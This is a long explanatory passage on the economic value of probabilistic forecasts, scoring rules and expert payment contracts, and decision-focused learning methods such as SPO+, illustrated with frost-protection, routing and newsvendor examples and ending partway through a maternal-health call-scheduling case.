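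Another of their constructions does show that miscalibration can destroy the value of good information. A forecaster gives a 51 percent chance of rain before every dry day and 49 percent before every rainy one. Anyone who knew this pattern could predict the weather perfectly, but a user who trusts the forecasts and takes protection when the chance of rain is above 50 percent is wrong every day. If protection costs 50 and an unprotected loss costs 100, this user pays 75 a day on average, compared with 50 if they had ignored the forecasts. Yet each forecast is only one percentage point away from a constant forecast of 50 percent, which would do no harm. Feng and colleagues use this to prove that no measure of usefulness to trusting users can both track the informativeness gap and change smoothly with the forecasts.

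They also compared four now-dated language models (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus) on ten kinds of questions about rain and the price of Bitcoin. One model was rarely at least as good as another for every user. But in more than 80 percent of the 60 pairings, one model was never worse than the other by more than 0.05 for any user.

On questions about rain on a single day, Gemini had the better Brier score (0.232 against Qwen's 0.252), while Qwen had the slightly better *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies (0.358 against 0.365). The informativeness gap was 0.215 in Gemini's favour and 0.082 in Qwen's, so the paper ranks Gemini higher. Gemini is a sensible choice for a company that knows nothing about its users. But Gemini's largest advantage was at a threshold of 0.65 and Qwen's was at 0.23, so someone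 with the grower's threshold of 0.2 should pick Qwen.

Improving calibration did not reliably make forecasts more useful either. Feng and colleagues applied six standard recalibration methods, and several reduced the calibration error but made the forecasts less useful on a substantial share of the tasks. Methods that sort forecasts into bins, for example, replace a range of probabilities with a single number, which can erase a distinction that a user needed.

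### Relative economic value

Meteorologists compare the value of forecasts across users with different costs by dividing it by the value of a perfect forecast:

relative economic value = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast).

A score of 0 means the forecast is worth no more than knowing the base rate, and 1 means it is as good as perfect. In the colder valley, the forecast of 0.1 or 0.5 gives these results for users who would all lose 100 to an unprotected frost:

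| Cost of protection | Value of the forecast | Value of a perfect forecast | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 14 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 10 | 21 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 5 | 18 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Information is most valuable to the user whose threshold equals the base rate of 0.3. Without a forecast, that user is undecided about whether to take protection, so even a little information can determine the choice. Users for whom protection is very cheap or very expensive have mostly decided already.

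Published figures often give the most that forecasts could be worth, which can be more than a user who trusts the probabilities would gain. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which evaluates six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, tries every probability as a trigger for each user and reports the best result. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) does the same and calls the result the maximum potential value, to distinguish it from the value at a trigger fixed in advance. This procedure does not penalize miscalibration. The forecaster who said 0.05 and 0.15 would score 0.36 for the grower, because a trigger of 0.1 separates the nights correctly, but a grower who took those probabilities at face value would lose money.

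*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to accuracy by recalibrating each model's output before scoring it. The paper compares three AI models with the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Two of the AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extreme weather in most settings, and the ranking changed little even for record-breaking events.

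The usual benchmark for probabilistic weather forecasts is ECMWF's ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. An event's forecast probability is the share of simulations in which it occurs. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) tested Google DeepMind's AI ensemble of the same name on the weather of 2019. Their example is a day-ahead forecast of a heatwave that occurs about once in seven years, for a user whose preparations cost a twentieth of the possible loss. GenCast's relative economic value for this user was 1.9 times that of ECMWF's ensemble.

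An ensemble is also worth more than a single forecast from the same kind of model. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) added random variation to Aardvark Weather, an AI model that works directly from raw observations and issues one forecast without probabilities, to turn it into an ensemble. It then measured the value of both versions for unusually high and low readings, each of which occurs about 10 percent of the time. One day ahead, the single forecast helped only users with thresholds between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble helped those between 0.01 and 0.89. Ten days ahead, the single forecast's peak value had dropped to 0.07, and the ensemble's was 0.32.

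Probabilities let users apply their own thresholds, whereas a single forecast gives everyone the same yes or no. But probabilities do not make up for a lack of information. At weather stations, neither version was useful for predicting strong winds from day 7 onwards. The ensemble also remained less accurate than ECMWF's, especially in the first few days.

Forecasts with similar accuracy can differ greatly in value. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared an AI ensemble called ArchesWeatherGen with ECMWF's ensemble on European weather in 2021. The two did about equally well for temperature on the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to numerical quantities. The researchers then simulated farmers deciding whether to protect their plants from frost, varying the costs and the temperature at which the plants die. With forecasts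 made 15 days ahead, farmers using the AI model had costs up to 15 percent lower than those using ECMWF's for hardy crops, and up to 11 percent higher for delicate ones. The differences were small for wind farm operators deciding how much power to promise. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because those decisions depend on the whole range of wind speeds, as the continuous ranked probability score does. They found no published cost functions for weather decisions, so they made up their own.

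The same sensitivity appears outside meteorology. In *Assessing the Economic Value of Probabilistic Forecasts*, McDonald, Thamotheram and colleagues (2016) treat a central bank's warning of high inflation as a cost-loss decision. A warning has a cost because businesses and households adjust to it, but unexpected inflation costs more. The Bank of England's published inflation forecasts and statistical model forecasts for New Zealand were clearly more accurate than a simple benchmark, but their economic advantage over it ranged from zero to just over 60 percent, depending on the ratio of the two costs.

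Forecasters can also increase value by changing what they predict. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* that most AI weather models predict the temperature at a few fixed hours. The lowest of those temperatures is never below the night's true minimum and is usually above it, so a grower who relies on it will underestimate the risk of frost. Their model, from the forecasting company Salient, predicts daily minimums and maximums directly. In the company's tests, its economic value was competitive with that of Google's FGN model and higher than that of ECMWF's ensemble for most variables. Salient chose the quantities for their usefulness, then trained the model with a proper score that rewarded accuracy, without using anyone's costs.

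### Paying for the right information

All these comparisons take the forecaster's knowledge as given. But someone has to acquire that knowledge by buying instruments, reading reports or running simulations. The strongest argument for rewarding usefulness is that it makes the reward for this work proportional to its value to the client.

*Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* stresses that strictly proper accuracy scores reward greater expertise as well as honesty. But to induce the right amount of research, the client needs to know a lot about what research costs the expert. The paper offers this as a reason to employ experts in-house instead of hiring consultants.

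Paying experts by an accuracy score can also lead them to buy the wrong information. Suppose an expert in the colder valley can buy one of two instruments at the same price. One produces the forecast of 0.1 or 0.5. The other identifies 10 nights in every 100 on which frost is certain, and leaves a risk of about 0.22 on the other 90. The second instrument improves the Brier score by 0.054 and the first by only 0.040, so an expert paid by the Brier score would buy the second. With that instrument, the grower would still protect every night and gain nothing. An expert paid a share of the grower's savings would buy the first.

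Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, work out how large that share should be when the client knows neither what information the expert could get nor what it would cost. They judge a contract by its worst-case *regret*, which is how much more the client could have earned, after costs, by knowing both of these things and directing the research themselves.

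Suppose the best available information is worth v and a single expert receives a share α of the gain. If the information costs the expert almost nothing to find, the client still pays αv for it. If it costs slightly more than αv, the expert does not acquire it, and the client misses a net gain of nearly (1 − α)v. The larger of these losses is smallest when α is one half, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no contract has a lower worst-case regret. With n experts who report together, the best contract gives each of them 1/(n + 1) of the gain. The guarantee weakens as the group grows, and with four experts the client may lose up to 80 percent of v.

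In the valley, the forecast of 0.1 or 0.5 is worth 5 a night, so the expert would earn half of that, 2.5. If the research costs 2, the expert does it and the grower keeps 2.5, compared with 3 if the grower could reimburse the cost instead. If the research costs 3, the expert doesn't do it, and the grower misses out on the 2 they would have gained with reimbursement.

The contract exposes the expert to large losses. Compared with always protecting the crop, leaving it unprotected saves 20 if there is no frost and loses 80 if there is. An expert with a half share therefore receives 10 if there is no frost and owes 40 if there is. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that such contracts are unusable where the law or lack of money limits what experts can be made to pay. They also concede that sharing the gain rewards accurate probabilities only as far as they help in choosing a good action. But they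 cite their earlier proof that it is the only way to reward honest recommendations without sometimes leading the expert to prefer information that is irrelevant to the decision.

### The score that best motivates effort

A client who cannot fine an expert may have to base payment on a score that stays between 0 and some maximum. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) examines which proper score of this kind gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to do research. In the model, everyone knows the prior probability, and the forecaster can either report it or do some research and report a better-informed probability. The best score maximizes the difference in expected reward between these two choices. The maximum reward is fixed at 1 because otherwise the client could strengthen any incentive by multiplying the payments.

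The answer is a threshold score with its threshold at the prior. Its curve G is V-shaped, with two straight lines that meet at the prior probability. For a prior of 0.3, one version of the payments is:

| Report | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Below 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

A forecaster who does no research expects a reward of 0.7 from either report. One who does the research expects 0.79 after learning that the risk is 0.5, or 0.9 after learning that it is 0.1. If both results are equally likely, the research adds 0.143 to the expected reward. With a reward of 1 minus the Brier penalty, it adds only 0.04, so the client would have to raise the maximum reward from 1 to about 3.6 to provide the same incentive.

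This score is best for the same reason relative economic value peaked at the base rate. Information is worth most to a user who is undecided without it, so putting all the weight on that user's threshold gives the strongest incentive. Moving some weight towards 0.5 would allow slightly more total weight under the cap on rewards, but not enough to make up for the lower value of information there.

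In return, the client gives up detail, because this score, like the grower's payoff, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 0.5 gets the same score for reporting 0.31 or 0.99. Li and colleagues observe that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper score makes the whole score strictly proper and barely weakens the incentive, but the reward for precision is then tiny too.

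The client also has to know the prior, though an estimate from past data is good enough. Without one, it is hard to beat the Brier score by much. If the best score for a known prior would add c to the reward, the Brier score adds at least c², and no score chosen without knowledge of the prior can guarantee more than 32c². When the research reveals little, c² is much smaller than c. For example, if c is 0.1, the Brier score is guaranteed to add only 0.01.

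The researchers came to the problem through teaching. They wanted students to review each other's work carefully, so they scored each review by how well it predicted the instructor's marks. Averaging the scores for every item on the marking sheet gave students little reason to read carefully if doing so would settle only one or two items. A better scheme lets each student choose, after reading, which one item to be scored on. If there are n items and careful reading reveals the mark for each with probability 1/n, the incentive to read carefully shrinks in proportion to 1/n under averaging, but does not shrink towards zero under the better scheme as n grows.

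This score has a further drawback for the grower, because its threshold is the prior of 0.3, while the grower's decision changes at 0.2. The table shows how much three sources of information would add to the grower's savings and to the expert's expected reward under each score.

| Source | Brier score | Best score for effort | Grower's savings per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.143 | 5 |
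| Certain frost on 10 nights in 100, otherwise 0.22 | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.25 or 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.036 | 0 |

The score designed to encourage effort pays well for two sources that the grower cannot use. If the useful research cost somewhat more than the search for certain frosts, the expert would choose the search, even though it doesn't help the grower. This problem does not arise in Li and colleagues' model, because their forecaster only decides whether to do a single piece of research.

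## How training on decision loss works and why it bends predictions

A share of the savings gives an expert a reason to look for information the grower can use. Engineers can apply the same idea to a predictive model through *decision-focused learning*, which adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions lead to decisions with low losses. The usual alternative, *two-stage training*, first fits the model for accuracy and then feeds its predictions to a decision procedure.

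A perfect model would lead to the best decisions however it was trained, but real models make errors, as Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) point out in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*. Training for accuracy spreads those errors without regard to how much they harm the decision. Training on decision loss shifts them to where they do less harm, even if the predictions end up further from the truth.

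### From features to costs and back

Suppose the grower has records of the temperature, humidity and cloud cover on past evenings, and of whether frost followed. One training step looks like this:

1. The model takes one evening's features and predicts the cost of each action. Protecting costs 20. If the model gives frost a probability of 0.15, the predicted cost of doing nothing is 15.
2. An optimizer picks the action with the lowest predicted cost, which is to do nothing.
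3. According to the records, frost came that night. Doing nothing cost 100 and protecting would have cost 20, so the decision loss is 80.
4. The training algorithm computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss.

The algorithm repeats these steps over the records many times. In *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018) write the gradient as a product of three effects: how the decision changes the loss, how the prediction changes the decision, and how the parameters change the prediction. Only the second is hard to compute.

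Most of this research concerns larger problems, such as routing a delivery van. A decision is then a list of numbers w, showing which roads the van takes, and the costs are a list c of travel times. The total cost, c·w, is the sum of the travel times on the chosen roads. Write ĉ for the predicted costs and w(ĉ) for the feasible decision with the lowest predicted cost. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define the *SPO loss*, named after their title, as

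SPO(ĉ, c) = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c).

This is the decision loss, written for problems of this kind.

If the model raises its forecast from 0.15 to 0.16, the grower still does nothing and the loss is still 80. The gradient is zero, so training does not push the forecast higher, even though a higher forecast would have been better. At 0.2 the decision switches and the loss jumps, so the gradient is undefined. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes the same pattern for any number of costs. The possible predictions divide into cones, one for each candidate decision, and the loss changes only when a prediction crosses into another cone, where it jumps abruptly. Averaging the loss over the possible outcomes for a given set of features does not help, because the average is also constant inside each cone.

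Trying every combination of parameters instead is impractical. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that yes-or-no classification is a special case of their problem, and even in that case, finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable for many kinds of model.

### A convex surrogate

One remedy is to train on a different loss that has a useful slope. Elmachtoub and Grigas propose the *SPO+ loss*:

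SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over feasible w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w(c) − c·w(c).

The derivation of SPO+ starts from the SPO loss, subtracts 2ĉ·w(ĉ) and adds it back. Two replacements then make the expression easier to minimize. The first replaces the decision w(ĉ), in the part that contains c − 2ĉ, with whichever feasible decision gives that part its largest value. The second replaces the lowest predicted cost, ĉ·w(ĉ), in the part that was added back, with ĉ·w(c), the predicted cost of the decision that was really best. Neither replacement can lower the total, so SPO+ is never below the SPO loss. SPO+ is also convex in ĉ, so a search over predictions can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global minimum.

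For the grower, the formula reduces to 120 − 200r on a frosty night and 200r − 20 on a frost-free one, where r is the forecast and any negative result counts as zero.

| Forecast | Decision loss, frost | SPO+, frost | Decision loss, no frost | SPO+, no frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 80 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

On a frosty night, SPO+ now falls steadily as the forecast rises, and keeps falling even after the forecast is high enough to produce the right decision. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, explain this safety margin with a choice between two items worth 5 and 10. The gradient of SPO+ is zero only when the predicted value of the better item is at least 2.5 higher than the other's, which is half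 the true difference. Another loss has zero gradient once the better item is barely ahead, for instance with predicted values of 8.01 and 8, where a small error on a new case could reverse the choice.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes the SPO loss if the true costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average. The grower's costs do neither, since an unprotected night costs either 0 or 100. Suppose the risk of frost is 0.3. The average SPO+ loss is 42 for a forecast of 0.25 but reaches its minimum of 30 at a forecast of 0.1. A grower who relied on a model trained this way would leave the crop unprotected, at an average cost of 30 instead of 20. The same mistake would occur at every risk between 0.2 and 0.5. For a yes-or-no event, one of the tailored scores from Buja and colleagues is a safer choice, because it is proper.

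### Smoothing the decision

Another remedy is to make the decision respond gradually to the prediction. Donti and colleagues work with problems in which this happens naturally, such as scheduling power generation when the penalties for over- and under-supply grow with the square of the error. Write f(w, r) for the predicted cost of decision w under prediction r. At the best decision, the slope of f with respect to w is zero. If r changes slightly, w has to move just enough to keep that slope at zero, so

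dw/dr = −f_wr / f_ww,

where f_ww is the curvature of the cost in w and f_wr is the rate at which its slope changes with r. Donti and colleagues extend this calculation to problems with constraints, where it becomes a set of linear equations. Their algorithm solves for the decision, observes its cost and sends the gradient back through those equations to the model.

When costs are proportional to the decision, as in routing, the curvature f_ww is zero and the formula no longer works. Wilder and colleagues therefore add a small penalty, γ times the sum of the squared entries of w, during training and remove it when they use the model.

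With γ = 2.5, the grower's optimizer increases protection gradually instead of switching from none to full at a forecast of 0.2. It protects none of the crop at a forecast of 0.15, half at 0.2 and all at 0.25, so raising the forecast by 0.01 within this range protects another 10 percent of the crop. If the true risk is 0.3 and the model forecasts 0.18, the gradient correctly pushes the forecast up.

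But if the model forecasts 0.05, the smoothed optimizer protects none of the crop, and a slightly higher forecast wouldn't change that. The gradient is therefore zero, even though the grower is losing 10 a night on average. Mandi and colleagues found this problem in simulations of choosing the best item from a list, where the gradient vanished whenever the smoothing was weak. A larger penalty widens the range of forecasts that give a nonzero gradient, but makes the training problem less like the real one. With a very large γ, the grower would protect about half the crop whatever the forecast.

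Mandi and colleagues recommend using a surrogate loss even with a smoothed optimizer. The gradient then includes a term for the difference between the right decision and the one the model led to, and this term stays large while the two differ. In their tests, training on a surrogate loss reduced decision loss more than minimizing decision loss directly.

### Indifference

These methods make it possible to train on decision loss, but the loss is still the same for all predictions that lead to the same decision. If a model predicts 30 minutes for one route and 40 for another, the driver takes the first. Predictions of 300 and 400 minutes lead to the same choice and have the same loss. Multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number leaves the SPO loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine their scale. The inflated predictions are useless to a customer who wants to know when the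 van will arrive, even though they don't affect the driver's choice.

The grower's model predicts only the cost of doing nothing, and the known cost of protection sets the scale for that prediction. Its forecasts, like the alarmist's, can still fall anywhere on the correct side of 0.2.

To show how far such predictions can stray from the data, Elmachtoub and Grigas fit a straight line to the cost of each of two roads, using 20 observations of a single feature that ranges from 0 to 2. The lines trained on SPO loss are far from the data, but they correctly predict which road is cheaper all 20 times. The loss only requires the two lines to cross at a feature value between 0.8 and 0.9, so infinitely many other pairs would achieve the same loss.

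An extreme case is a model that predicts a cost of zero for everything. Every feasible decision is then tied for the lowest predicted cost. If the loss gives the model credit for the best of the tied decisions, the model achieves a perfect score without learning anything. Elmachtoub and Grigas rule this out by assuming that the user picks the worst of the tied decisions:

SPO(ĉ, c) = max over all w tied for the lowest predicted cost of c·w − c·w(c).

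An all-zero prediction now has the highest possible loss. But this rule does not restore the scale, because predictions of 0.003 and 0.004 minutes are not tied and so still score as well as 30 and 40.

The rival surrogate loss that Mandi and colleagues examine has the same weakness. It is the predicted cost of the truly best decision minus the lowest predicted cost of any decision, so the loss is zero when all predictions are zero. Subtracting the true costs from the predicted ones in this formula fixes the problem.

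SPO+ loss, by contrast, depends on the size of the predicted costs. Liu and Grigas (2021) restate the earlier theorem in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*. If the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average, and that average has a single best decision, then the true average is the only prediction that minimizes expected SPO+ loss. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data would then learn costs on the right scale.

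That result depends on the factor of 2 in the formula. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) uses a version for linear models without the factor. Dropping it doesn't change the decisions, but under the same conditions the best prediction becomes twice the average cost. Anyone who wants to reuse the predictions therefore needs to know which version produced them.

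Liu and Grigas also show how closely a model must approach the minimum of SPO+ to guarantee good decisions. For problems such as routing, where the feasible set has flat sides and corners, halving the bound on excess decision loss requires cutting the excess SPO+ loss to about a quarter. If the feasible set is smoothly rounded, halving the excess SPO+ loss is enough.

A simpler way to keep predictions realistic is to include accuracy in the training loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining SPO loss with squared error, and Donti and colleagues say that in practice one would usually combine decision loss with a measure of statistical fit. Even a small weight on accuracy makes training favor predictions of 30 and 40 minutes over 300 and 400. A larger weight can also change the decisions if the model cannot fit the data well everywhere.

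### Misspecification

A misspecified model has to be wrong somewhere, and the training loss determines where. Liu's example has two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a feature x, such as the weather. The fixed-cost route is the better choice only when x is below about 1. A least-squares line fits the observed costs of the variable route well, but a driver who relies on it would take the fixed-cost route whenever x is below 4. Another line fits the data much worse, but it crosses a cost of 1 at the right value of x and leads to nearly optimal decisions.

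Here is a version with made-up numbers, in which five values of x are equally common.

| x | True average cost of the variable route | Least-squares line | Line with the right switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.46 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.78 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | −0.26 | −0.4 |

The least-squares line has an average squared error of 0.54, against 1.19 for the other line. But the least-squares line predicts costs above 1 when x is 2 or 4, so the driver takes the fixed-cost route at a cost of 1 when the variable route would have cost 0.8 or 0.5. The other line leads to the right choice every time. Most of its squared error comes from predicting 1.2 instead of 3.5 when x is 0, which doesn't change the driver's choice because both costs are above 1.

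A curve flexible enough to match the true averages would have predicted the costs accurately and led to the right choices. A straight line cannot do both here, because it cannot fit both the steep part on the left and the flat part on the right. Training on decision loss fits the line to get the switching point right, which makes its predictions less accurate elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to collecting data. Liu notes that observations of x above 4 improve the fit but add little to decisions that are already clear, and recommends collecting mainly values between 0 and 2. If every cost for x below 1 rose by 5, the data would change greatly by standard statistical measures, but the best decisions would stay the same.

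The features a model uses can also contain errors. Caunhye and colleagues give the example of planning a wind farm with weather data for the whole region instead of the exact site. Their robust version of the SPO loss assumes the worst feature error within a set range and trains the model to limit the resulting decision loss. This can also move predictions away from the most accurate ones, because the model must allow for cases where a small feature error would change the decision.

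### Compensation for a crude decision rule

Even a perfectly flexible model can learn to predict the wrong number if the decision procedure uses its predictions badly. Suppose a shop sells a product for which demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units. Each unit of unmet demand costs the shop 4 and each unsold unit costs 1. The shop orders whatever number the model predicts.

An accurate forecast of average demand is 50. If the shop orders 50, it expects to pay 12.5 for unsold stock and 50 for shortages, or 62.5 in total. If the model predicts 80 instead and the shop orders 80, it expects to pay 32 for unsold stock and 8 for shortages. This total of 40 is the lowest expected cost of any order.

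Training reaches 80 by following the gradient. After a shortage, one more unit would have saved 4, so the algorithm raises the prediction by four small steps. After a surplus, one fewer unit would have saved 1, so it lowers the prediction by one step. The steps balance when surpluses are four times as common as shortages, which means demand is below the prediction 80 percent of the time. Operations researchers call this the *newsvendor problem*, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

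The distortion comes entirely from the shop's rule, which does not account for shortages costing more than surpluses. The zero-gradient problem does not arise here, because every change in the prediction changes the order, and the model is not misspecified, since it can predict any number. Training adds the missing allowance for shortages to the forecast, much as a forecaster might exaggerate the risk of frost to a grower who distrusts forecasts.

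This works well as long as only this shop uses the number, its costs stay the same and it keeps ordering exactly what the model predicts. A supplier who added up the forecasts for ten such shops would expect to sell 800 units, although their combined demand averages 500. If a surplus became as expensive as a shortage, the best order would fall to 50, but the model would keep predicting 80 until someone retrained it. And if a new manager learned that shortages were expensive and added 30 units to every forecast, the shop would order 110, more than it could ever sell.

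An undistorted probabilistic forecast avoids these problems by giving the whole distribution of demand, from 0 to 100. The optimizer can then calculate the order of 80 from the shop's costs, and the supplier can read the average demand of 50 from the same forecast. The expected cost is again 40, so for the newsvendor, correcting the decision rule lowers the cost as much as bending the prediction does.

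Liu explains that when the total cost is proportional to the unknown quantities, as travel time is in routing, an optimizer needs only their true averages to make the best decision. The newsvendor's cost is not proportional to demand, because it falls as demand rises to the quantity ordered and then increases. With one product, the 80 percent level of demand can replace the average. But Liu describes problems with several products in which no single set of predicted demands leads to the best order, so even a distorted point forecast cannot make up for the missing probabilities.

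### When training for accuracy leads to better decisions

Decision-focused learning targets the cost directly, but it does not always produce lower-cost decisions than other methods. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, where they compare it with two-stage training and with a method that skips the model and picks whichever decision would have cost least on past data. They measure *regret*, the expected cost of the chosen decision minus that of the best possible one.

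If the model is misspecified, two-stage training has the highest regret in the long run and the method without a model has the lowest. If the model is well specified and there is plenty of data, the order reverses, and for any level of regret, two-stage training is no more likely than decision-focused learning to exceed it. The theorem applies to smooth problems with curved expected costs. Two-stage training here means *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

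The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical result in statistics. When the model is correct and there is enough data, maximum likelihood estimates the parameters with the smallest variance that standard methods can achieve. Near the best decision, regret grows with the square of the error in the parameters, so smaller errors mean less regret. Decision-focused learning estimates the same parameters but uses only the part of the data that affects costs, which makes its estimates noisier.

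A second shop, with the same costs as the first, shows the size of the effect. Its demand follows an exponential distribution, in which low demand is common and very high demand is rare. The shop knows the shape of the distribution but not its average, which is 50. With these costs and exponential demand, the best order is about 1.61 times the average, or 80.5.

Two-stage training sets the order by averaging the recorded demand and multiplying by 1.61. Decision-focused learning picks the order that would have been cheapest on the records, which is the level that demand stayed below on 80 percent of days. With 100 days of records, the expected regret is about 0.65 for two-stage training and 1.0 for decision-focused learning. Two-stage training does better because the average uses the exact demand on every day, while the 80 percent level depends mainly on how many days fell above or below it.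 The difference is small compared with the expected cost of even the best order, which is about 80.

Now suppose a third shop uses the same exponential model, but its demand is spread evenly between 40 and 60. Two-stage training finds the correct average of 50 and orders 80.5 units, at an expected cost of 30.5. The best order is 56, with an expected cost of 8. More data will not close this gap. Decision-focused learning gets close to 56 by fitting an average demand of about 35, which is lower than demand on any day but compensates for the model's wrong distribution shape.

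Under the 2023 theorem, even a tiny flaw in the model is enough to reverse the ranking when data is unlimited, and every real model has flaws. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025), by Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, derives bounds for limited data that account for how wrong the model is. Decision-focused learning does better when the model is clearly wrong, but two-stage training is less likely to produce very large regrets when the model is nearly right.

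*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods by two kinds of error: bias, which a flawed model would cause even with unlimited data, and variance, which comes from having a limited sample. Two-stage training has the lowest variance and the highest bias, the method without a model has the reverse, and decision-focused learning is in between on both. Two-stage training has the lowest regret when the model's flaws are much smaller than the sampling error, and the highest when they are much larger. When the two are similar, the ranking depends on the problem.

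For the second shop, the variance advantage of two-stage training is about 35 divided by the number of days of records. With 100 days, two-stage training is better as long as the flaws in the exponential model cost less than about 0.35 a day. With 1,000 days, the limit is 0.035. More data therefore favours decision-focused learning unless the model is exactly right.

The kind of flaw matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues show that a small flaw has a negligible effect on decisions if it resembles a change in the model's own parameters, because fitting those parameters can compensate for it. Large flaws can also be harmless by luck. The first shop's demand is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the shop fitted an exponential distribution to it, two-stage training would get the shape badly wrong but still find the average of 50. The shop would then order about 80.5 units, half a unit more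 than the best order, at an extra cost of less than 0.01.

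## What experiments show about decisions gained and accuracy lost

Only experiments can show how flawed real models are and how much those flaws worsen decisions. Donti and colleagues ran some of the earliest, comparing two-stage and decision-focused training on inventory ordering, power scheduling and battery trading.

The stock-ordering experiments used simulated demand, so it was known which models were correct. When demand was linear, two-stage training of a linear model gave the lowest costs. When demand was nonlinear, the linear model did very badly with two-stage training and much better with decision-focused training. Both results fit the theorems in the previous section. But a neural network flexible enough to represent the true demand also did better with decision-focused training, because two-stage training needed more data to fit the network well, and the theorem that favours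 two-stage training for correct models assumes plenty of data.

The power-scheduling test used more than eight years of records from a real grid. An operator had to schedule generation for each of the next 24 hours, and a unit of shortage cost 100 times as much as a unit of surplus. The network trained for accuracy had smaller forecast errors, but the decision-focused network's schedules cost 38.6 percent less. They also cost 8.6 percent less than those from a network trained on squared error with extra weight on the costly cases.

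Such training can bias a forecast. In this test, Donti and colleagues modeled forecast errors as a bell curve of constant width, which they knew to be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the model forecasts a demand of 100 for some hour, with a standard deviation of 5. If we count only the costs of shortage and surplus, the best schedule is 2.33 standard deviations above the forecast, or about 112. If the standard deviation at that hour is really 10, the operator should schedule about 123. Because the optimizer still uses a standard deviation of 5, it will choose 123 only if the model forecasts 112, so training on cost pushes the forecast up by 12. The schedule is then right, but the forecast overstates average demand by 12.

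The battery results were weaker. Decision-focused training had the lower average loss under all four sets of priorities, by between 2 and 102 percent, but the ranges of results over ten runs overlapped in every case. The 102 percent is a change from −1.45 to −2.92, where a negative loss is a gain.

Wilder and colleagues tested three problems with discrete choices: dividing an advertising budget, matching pairs and recommending a varied set of films. They concluded that standard measures of accuracy are a poor guide to how useful a model will be for making decisions. Mandi and colleagues compared eleven methods on seven problems and found that two-stage training was competitive on some of them. *End-to-End Decision-Focused Prediction in Dynamic Bike-Sharing Rebalancing* (Fu, Wan and Luo, 2026) used records from the Hubway bike-sharing scheme to plan how to move bikes between stations. Its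 decision-focused forecasts cut the system's losses by up to 56 percent compared with leading two-stage methods.

### Choosing whom to call

All these tests used simulated or historical data. *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma, Mate and colleagues, 2023) describes the first large field trial of decision-focused learning. The researchers ran it in 2022 with ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90 percent of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many gradually stop listening, and 22 percent leave the programme within three months. A personal call from a health worker can bring them back, but the charity can make only a limited number of these calls each week.

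The researchers counted a mother as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. For each mother, a model predicted four probabilities of being engaged the next week, one for each combination of whether she was engaged now and whether she received a call. An algorithm then turned the four probabilities into a *Whittle index*, which measures the long-run value of calling her. If the charity earned a bonus for each mother it did not call, her index would be the bonus that made calling her and not calling her equally attractive. Each week, health workers called the 300 mothers with the highest indices.

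Like the grower with enough fuel for only ten nights, the charity needs only a correct ranking. Suppose that neither of two mothers, Asha and Bina, is engaged this week, and that the charity can call only one of them and looks only one week ahead.

| | Asha, no call | Asha, call | Bina, no call | Bina, call | Whom to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of engaging | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Asha |
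| Model X | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Asha |
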